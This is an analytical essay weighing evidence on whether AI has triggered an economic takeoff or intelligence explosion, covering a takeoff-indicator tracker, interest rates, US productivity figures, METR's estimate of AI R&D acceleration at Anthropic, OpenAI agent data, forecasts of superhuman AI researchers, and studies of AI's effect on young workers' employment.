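The lab adds five measures to the three remaining tests: output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use, and what it calls the network-adjusted private capital share. This last measure is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier in the chain. At 100%, other machines would produce all of an industry's machines and materials without human labour.

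The lab rates all 12 indicators by the same procedure:

1. It transforms each indicator so that an increase points towards takeoff. Shares can't exceed 100%, so it replaces each share s with log(s / (1 − s)), which has no ceiling.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows an unusually high or low value to carry over into later periods.
3. It uses the fitted model to simulate many artificial histories, and fits a new trend to each. This allows for uncertainty about the original trend.
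4. From each new model, it simulates values for the years after 2019. It centres them on the trend's level in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year.
5. It compares a one-year average of the real data with the simulated range. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

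As of May 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence of takeoff, three showed mild evidence, seven were neutral and none was contradictory. The ratings on the tracker's web page, which the lab updates monthly, give the same totals. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

| Indicator | Rating | The lab's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | Strong | Continues its long upward trend |
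| Software and research as a share of private business assets | Strong | Continues its long upward trend |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | Has recovered since the pandemic and is rising |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
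| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | Elevated, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Capital share in electronics, counting suppliers | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest capital share in any industry, counting suppliers | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
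| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |

### How strong is "strong" evidence?

Both of the strong ratings come from trends that began long before generative AI. The procedure makes this likely, because it compares today's values with the level of 2010 and not with where the old trend would have led. Suppose that a share rises by 0.3 percentage points every year, and that its random variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By 2020, it is 3 points above its 2010 level. The 95th percentile of the simulated range is only about 2.5 points above that level, so the lab would rate the share as strong evidence more than two years before ChatGPT came out, though nothing about the trend had changed. (This ignores the averaging and the uncertainty about the trend.)

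The rule can also miss a real change. If the share had instead fallen by 0.3 points a year from 2010 to 2019 and then risen by 0.5 points a year, it would be only 0.8 points above its 2010 level in 2026. The rule would still classify this as neutral, despite the sharp reversal in 2019.

The lab chose the rule deliberately, because it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. This makes some sense, since a takeoff could grow out of decades of automation. But we would also expect the capital share to rise steadily if the old trend continued and AI had no effect on it, so a steady rise does little to separate the two possibilities. A second rating that compared each indicator with a projection of its past trend would help show whether anything had sped up.

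Some high readings would also occur by chance. If all 12 indicators had fluctuated independently around their 2010 levels, five or more would reach the 80th percentile about 7% of the time. The indicators overlap, so the true figure is probably higher.

It matters more which indicators are rising than how many. Three of the five positive ratings concern the kinds of assets that businesses own, and another concerns electricity. These can rise because companies are spending heavily on AI, whether or not the spending pays off. Messer (2026) points out in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that large technology companies put more than $300 billion into data centres, chips and power supply in 2025, and that growth would look flatter without this spending. Messer founded an AI software company and expects the benefits to appear in productivity within five to eight years. So far, all three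 measures of output and productivity on the tracker are neutral. The capital share in electronics, which would approach 100% in an economy where machines built computers without human help, hasn't risen either.

Neutral ratings are weaker evidence about the near future than about the past. The lab chose direct measures of economic effects over more speculative leading indicators, so the tracker would probably show a takeoff only after it had begun. Investment that raises output years later can also lower measured productivity at first, a pattern called the J-curve. Financial markets might give an earlier signal, because investors act on what they expect.

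### Should interest rates rise first?

People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in the future or to die soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that either expectation should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), because borrowers have to offer lenders a higher return when people want to save less and borrow more. If investors expect AI to push growth above 30% a year or to cause human extinction, real rates should therefore rise before either happens.

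The standard formula behind the argument is

r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, and g is the expected growth of consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year adds 28 percentage points to the interest rate.

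Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked government bonds from four countries and professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher long-term real rates tended to be followed by faster growth, and higher growth forecasts went with higher rates. They describe the bond correlations as suggestive because the observations aren't independent of each other. The argument also relies on extrapolating the relationship far beyond the growth rates in their data.

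In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low rates are good evidence that investors weren't confident of a takeoff, but investors could still have thought there was a modest chance of it. Suppose that γ is 1 and that investors expect growth of 2% a year, unless a takeoff raises it to 30% for the last 10 of the next 30 years.

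| Probability of takeoff | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.1 percentage points |
| 100% | 9.3 percentage points |

The first rise is small because a bond keeps its full value if the takeoff doesn't happen. A 10% chance that the bond will be worth nothing to its owner can lower its price by at most 10%, which would raise a 30-year interest rate by about 0.35 percentage points. The same limit applies to extinction and to any value of γ. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide a rise that small.

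It isn't certain that interest rates should rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The kind of growth matters because people might save more if they expected AI to create something worth waiting for, such as extra decades of healthy life for sale in 2045. By contrast, Maresca (2025) models households competing to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives, and still predicts significant upward pressure on interest rates well before any breakthrough. Nordhaus's 2017 version predicted that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated.

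Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked the yields on US government bonds around each of 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Dropping any one, two or three of the releases didn't remove the pattern.

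Taken at face value, the standard formula would imply that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. With a γ of 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither reading fits easily with a belief among investors that a takeoff has come closer and will make everyone rich.

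Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI might move wealth towards rich households that save a large part of their income, and their savings would push rates down. It might also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. They cite a related study by Björkegren, which found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Thirty dates are a small sample, and economists can't tell from the data which explanation is right. But if good news about AI can lower interest rates, they can't treat low rates as clear evidence that investors dismiss AI, or rising rates as clear evidence of a coming takeoff.

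### One strong quarter

The latest American productivity figures look more dramatic than anything on the tracker. Labour productivity (output per hour worked) in non-farm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew at the same rate, and hours worked didn't change.

An annual rate shows how much output per hour would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a full year. In the third quarter itself, output per hour rose by about 1.2%. It rose by 2.4% over the whole year to the third quarter, so growth in the other three quarters averaged only about 1.6% at an annual rate.

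| Period | Labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate | 4.9% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the quarter's productivity growth at 3.6%, then raised the estimate by 1.3 percentage points, almost entirely because it revised output upward. That revision is more than half the long-run growth rate. The full-year estimate changed much less, from 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. Productivity last grew this fast in the third quarter of 2020, before ChatGPT was released, when businesses were reopening after pandemic closures. One strong quarter is therefore poor evidence of a new trend, though a new trend would also start this way.

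The improvement since 2019 is better established. Output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the growth rate of 2007 to 2019. Some of this could come from AI, but nearly three years of that period came before ChatGPT. In August 2026, workers reported time savings from AI that added up to 2.1% of all working hours. If employers had turned all of that time into extra output, it would have added roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release, a respectable contribution but very far from a takeoff. This estimate leaves out work that AI agents do alone, but it also counts saved time that surely didn't all become output.

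The gains were also uneven. Output per hour rose by 5.0% over the year at nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. The bureau measures manufacturing output differently, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, economy-wide automation should eventually raise productivity in factories too.

Labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share falls when labour costs per unit of output rise more slowly than the prices businesses charge. Over the year, unit labour costs rose by 1.8%, while the bureau's figures for pay imply that consumer prices rose by about 3.5%. AI replacing workers could cause this, but so could businesses raising prices without changing how they work.

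A record low is also less surprising than it sounds, because a share that has been falling for a long time often sets new records. A better test for a takeoff is whether the fall has sped up. If labour receives 52.7%, capital receives the other 47.3%. At the rate Nordhaus used, 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in about 70 years, or around 2096. He expected it at almost exactly that time, so a decade of newer data, including four years of generative AI, has hardly changed his estimate.

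### What would growth look like during a takeoff?

During a takeoff, the growth rate would have to keep rising for years. Kurzweil's theory implies the same, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited*, because accelerating technology should make income growth accelerate too. Constant growth of 4.9% a year in output per hour would be remarkable for the United States, but output per hour would still take more than 14 years to double.

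US business output grew by 2.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If this growth rate doubled every two years, it would be 5.2% in 2028, 10.4% in 2030 and 20.8% in 2032, just above Nordhaus's threshold. Economists could still mistake the takeoff for a strong boom in 2028, but that mistake would be hard to make by 2030, provided the growth came from new technology rather than a recovery after a war or recession.

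The other statistics would have to change quickly as well. To go from 47.3% to 80% in those six years, capital's share would have to rise by about 5.5 percentage points a year, more than ten times as fast as in Nordhaus's projection. Growth would also have to come increasingly from machines and software rather than longer hours or more workers, and spread beyond the companies that build data centres.

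The faster capital improved, the less warning the statistics would give. In Nordhaus's model, once almost all income goes to capital, a 10% yearly rise in capital's productivity makes the part of growth that comes from reinvestment double about every seven years. If all capital improved as fast as AI software has recently, about threefold a year, that part would double in less than eight months, too fast for yearly statistics to follow. But most capital is in things like buildings and vehicles, which improve far more slowly, so AI would have to replace or redesign much of the physical economy before growth could accelerate that quickly.

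## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most direct way to test whether an intelligence explosion has begun is to look for its feedback loop inside the companies that build AI. The companies' records could show the effects within months, probably much sooner than national statistics would, but few outsiders see those records.

It isn't enough for AI to help with AI research. Suppose that AI makes this research twice as fast, once and for all. Developers then make two years' progress every year, and a graph of capability bends upwards once and continues as a steeper line. Even that may be too optimistic, because researchers would also use up the easy ideas twice as fast. In an explosion, each generation of AI has to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty. (As Ord showed, growth reaches infinity only if the time between generations also shrinks towards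 zero.)

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR sent about 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

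METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the earlier trend.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
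| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making nearly two years' worth of progress in one. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure could understate its acceleration.

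The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model and an otherwise constant rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made the single jump much less plausible.

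Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is believable, since a record of which methods sped up research would be valuable to a competitor. But the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's conclusion partly on trust, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

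Anthropic's public statements were less informative than its private ones. In August it wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

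Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed this early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

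### Did reasoning models cause the acceleration?

AI progress can accelerate without AI causing it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to earlier results and tested how well it predicted later ones, mainly from the next six months.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fit these measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast.

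The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

Two straight lines imply that progress sped up once and then continued at a steady, faster rate. Several upward-bending curves also predicted the results well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate. It links the change to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when developers also began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores. People could have made all of these changes without much help from AI.

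Reasoning models could also affect METR's comparison, because its earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose Anthropic's pace of progress was 1 for the first ten months of that period and 2.5 for the other nine. The average would be about 1.7, so a pace that stayed at 2.5 after October 2025 would look like a 1.5-fold acceleration. This might explain part of METR's result, but only if Anthropic's models followed the pattern that Epoch AI found.

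Both studies mostly cover tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Developers can train models on these tasks more easily than on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Progress in other parts of AI research, such as deciding which problem to work on, may not have sped up as much.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Anthropic redacted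 METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders have tried to test it with simple models.

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Capability depends on training compute and software efficiency. If software normally provides half of all progress and compute growth stays the same, the pace of software progress has to triple to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If software provides two-thirds, its pace has to increase to 2.5 times the original. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty.

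Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. AI would therefore have to multiply research labour by about four to nine to make software progress two to three times as fast.

AI's contribution would have to keep growing beyond that multiple to hold progress at double its old pace. Researchers would use up the easy ideas faster, so each further improvement would take more work, while the number of human researchers would grow no faster than before. Cotra estimates that, under today's conditions, the necessary multiple would reach about ten after several months. A doubled pace that lasted for years would therefore be a sign that AI's help was getting stronger, whereas one that faded after a year would suggest a one-time boost.

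Anthropic's employees informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure but supports it only weakly. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave little weight to the results of a staff survey because of the sample size, the wording, and earlier research in which people had trouble judging such effects. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

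Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a larger role to the computers that run experiments. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more computing power for them, because otherwise they would have to wait to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To triple software progress with labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by about 7.4. If research compute grew by the same factor as labour, tripling both would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that in that case AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's exponent of 0.55 gives a similar share for labour, 44%.

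METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments can use more and more computing power even if the final training runs don't. AI could still be the underlying cause if Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster. But a loop that needs many more chips each round can go only as fast as the company can get them, so it is less likely to accelerate out of control than one that needs only better software.

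### What can OpenAI's agents do alone?

By its own measurements, OpenAI reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) counted 3.1 working days of effort by AI agents for every day of human work in its research organisation in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

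An agent's working day can't be compared directly with a person's, because an agent may spend hours on something useless. The share of tasks that agents complete is more informative. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help in October, up from 23% in March.

In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

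The work that AI does less well limits how much it can speed up a whole project. Imagine a project with 50 hours of monitoring and 50 hours of inference coding, in which researchers spend no time on tasks that AI completes. They still have to do 10.5 hours of monitoring and 37.5 hours of coding, so the project goes about twice as fast. If AI then became perfect at monitoring, 37.5 hours would remain, and the project would go only 2.7 times as fast as without AI. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time, and it says overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of activity.

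People still make most of the important decisions. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record can't be attributed to AI alone.

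Use of AI has grown faster than the success rate. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by the November report, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. The unaided success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast progress. But to establish that the feedback loop is getting stronger, OpenAI would have to show that the time saved leads to better models sooner, and that those models save even more time.

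### An AI researcher in 2027?

The AI Futures Project takes METR's assessment as strong evidence that such a loop is under way. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the total pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI's part is 1.8 when the 80% is applied to the increase (1 + 0.8), or about 1.74 when it is applied as an exponent (2^0.8). METR's wider range makes the result much less certain. By the exponent method, AI's part would be only about 1.2 if the total acceleration were 1.3, and about 2.4 if it were 3.

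Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ a team of the best human researchers in the world without AI. This goes further than the group's automated coder, which only has to replace software engineers.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

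All the forecasters in the group now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

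| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
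| The group's full model, limited to simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in either source would affect more than one date. Some of the simple methods also leave out any speedup in progress from further automation, which would make their dates earlier.

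The earliest date is probably the least reliable. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Keeping only the simulations that match this figure therefore relies on outcomes that were very unlikely under the model. Either the model was wrong, which makes its later forecasts doubtful too, or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model went wrong but couldn't work out why, and their overall forecasts are later than February. They published quickly and warn of possible errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

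### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam came to the opposite conclusion in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

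Naam argues that AI progress gets harder as it continues. Developers have to use exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam also thinks that impressive figures on AI use translate into much smaller gains in actual progress, and cites OpenAI's data as evidence that the feedback loop is weak.

A simple model helps to compare this with METR's estimate. Let s be the strength of the loop, measured so that the loop just sustains itself when s is 1. Naam's estimate then puts s between 0.1 and 0.2. If each improvement leads to further improvements s times as large, the total gain is

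1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

times the original one. The same formula gives the long-run effect on the pace of progress if human effort keeps growing at its usual rate and s is constant. With an s of 0.1 to 0.2, AI makes progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast. A lasting 1.7-fold speed-up requires an s of about 0.41, which is two to four times Naam's estimate but still well short of 1.

The figure of 1.7 is therefore possible without a runaway. It could come from a loop that makes progress permanently faster but doesn't sustain itself. It could also be a temporary burst, because a sudden improvement in AI can speed up research by more than the long-run amount until the easiest new ideas run out. At the low end of METR's range, AI's part is about 1.2, which even a loop as weak as Naam estimates could explain.

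Naam published almost six weeks before METR's assessment, which mainly weakens Naam's claim that there are no signs of acceleration. That claim was more defensible for someone who could see only public models, although Epoch AI had already found acceleration in April. One year of faster progress does less to answer Naam's doubts about whether the loop can sustain itself. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that finding.

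The debate continued in November but did not settle Naam's estimate. Noah Smith, whose blog had published the post, returned to it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), where he questioned whether people concerned about AI safety should focus on an intelligence explosion at all. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replied to other sceptics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He agrees that current models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn.

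Other writers disagree about how strong the loop could become. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential because more agents and computing power also bring more waste and repetition. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress once AI does all the research. Naam could be right about today's loop even if a fully automated one would be strong enough to sustain acceleration.

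### Which measurement would decide?

The most useful number is how much AI speeds up software progress after accounting for computing power and staff. Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree about how it will change. One version of the AI Futures Project's model assumes that AI's contribution to overall progress rose from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November. In another six months, it would reach 2.2-fold if it rose by the same amount, or 2.4-fold if it grew by the same factor. If it instead stayed near 1.7-fold or fell back towards 1.25-fold, that would support Naam's view.

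Adjusting for computing power is essential because a benchmark trend alone could make the gains from extra compute look like self-improvement. Under Tadepalli's formula, a company that quadrupled its research compute without any change in labour would make software progress 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). Developers would therefore need to report how much computing power they used for experiments and how much less training compute each new model needed to match the previous one.

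Experiments could measure AI's contribution more directly. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using either its newest model or last year's, and compare how long they take to reach the same result. Such trials are getting harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models speed up software developers, but that its trial method had become unreliable.

A trial would show how much a better model helps with current problems, but not whether that help grows faster than the problems get harder. To find that out, researchers would have to follow several generations of models and record how long each equal gain in capability took. If the gains came sooner each time while computing power and staff grew no faster than before, the feedback loop would be getting stronger. If developers needed more and more chips to maintain the same pace, AI would be helping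 them keep up with harder problems without causing an intelligence explosion.

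## Have work and institutions changed abruptly?

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but American productivity statistics show no comparable acceleration. Other workplaces could also have changed abruptly without moving the national averages. A local threshold is one that a single occupation, industry or institution crosses while the rest of society changes little. Evidence of a crossing should show the earlier trend and a clear departure from it, and should rule out causes other than AI. Ruling out other causes is hard for changes after November 2022, because ChatGPT came out while businesses were still adjusting to the pandemic and to a steep rise in interest rates.

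### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

More than 90% of respondents said that AI had not affected the number of jobs at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. A few firms could still have changed a great deal. If the other 11% had all become 5% more productive, the average gain would be only about 0.55%.

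The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they thought AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from producing more, and half from employing fewer people. Yotzov and colleagues call these effects sizable, which is fair given how slowly productivity has grown in many rich countries. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75 percentage points a year, which is roughly a third of the country's long-run productivity growth. A gain of that size would be welcome, but it would hardly be an abrupt change.

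Executives know their firms well, but they have no special knowledge of what the next generation of AI will be able to do. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, so the two groups disagree about whether AI will add or cut jobs.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an abrupt change in employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025. The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

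Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with keeping pace, the shortfall in exposed jobs is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

A year earlier it was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off, and base salaries hardly changed.

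Even a shortfall this large barely affects total employment. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall among those workers would remove at most 0.6% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6% over the same period.

The relative decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations began before ChatGPT's release. Early in the pandemic, their employment in these occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points from mid-2020 to mid-2026. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, returning the gap to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 points came afterward.

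That works out at about 5.4 points a year before ChatGPT and 4.7 points a year after it, so the decline didn't speed up. The case for a break depends instead on the decline continuing past late 2022, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal would have levelled off. This is a good argument against a pandemic rebound as the only cause, but it doesn't show that AI kept the decline going.

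They also tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects.

| What the estimate allows for | Employment change in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

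Interest rates are a poor explanation because they matter most in occupations like construction, where AI can do little. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had already concluded this in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Remote work is a more contested explanation. Lambert and Schindler found in online profiles and job advertisements that remote work accounts for much of the link with AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data.

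Education matters most of the three factors, but its role is hard to interpret. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. But the pandemic also disrupted the education of people now entering graduate jobs. With all three factors included, the remaining 8 points are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

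Some details do point towards AI. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use the chatbot Claude to automate tasks, rather than those where they mainly use it to assist their work. They are also largest in the states that use Claude most. Those states may differ in other ways, but the pattern across occupations is harder to explain by interest rates or remote work.

A larger doubt is whether the ADP sample, which has few small firms, represents the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, within the margin of error, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration, and changes in how the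 Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Entry-level hiring has therefore plausibly departed from its trend in white-collar industries, but it is much less clear that it has done so across the American economy.

### Why did a Danish study find almost nothing?

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots could plausibly affect. Most of their employers encouraged them to use chatbots, yet the economic effects were minimal.

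The update *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) rules out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. It also finds no effect among early adopters, heavy users or people in early-career jobs. But employers created new tasks, such as checking AI output, and some workers who adopted AI moved to better-paid occupations, though too few to raise average earnings.

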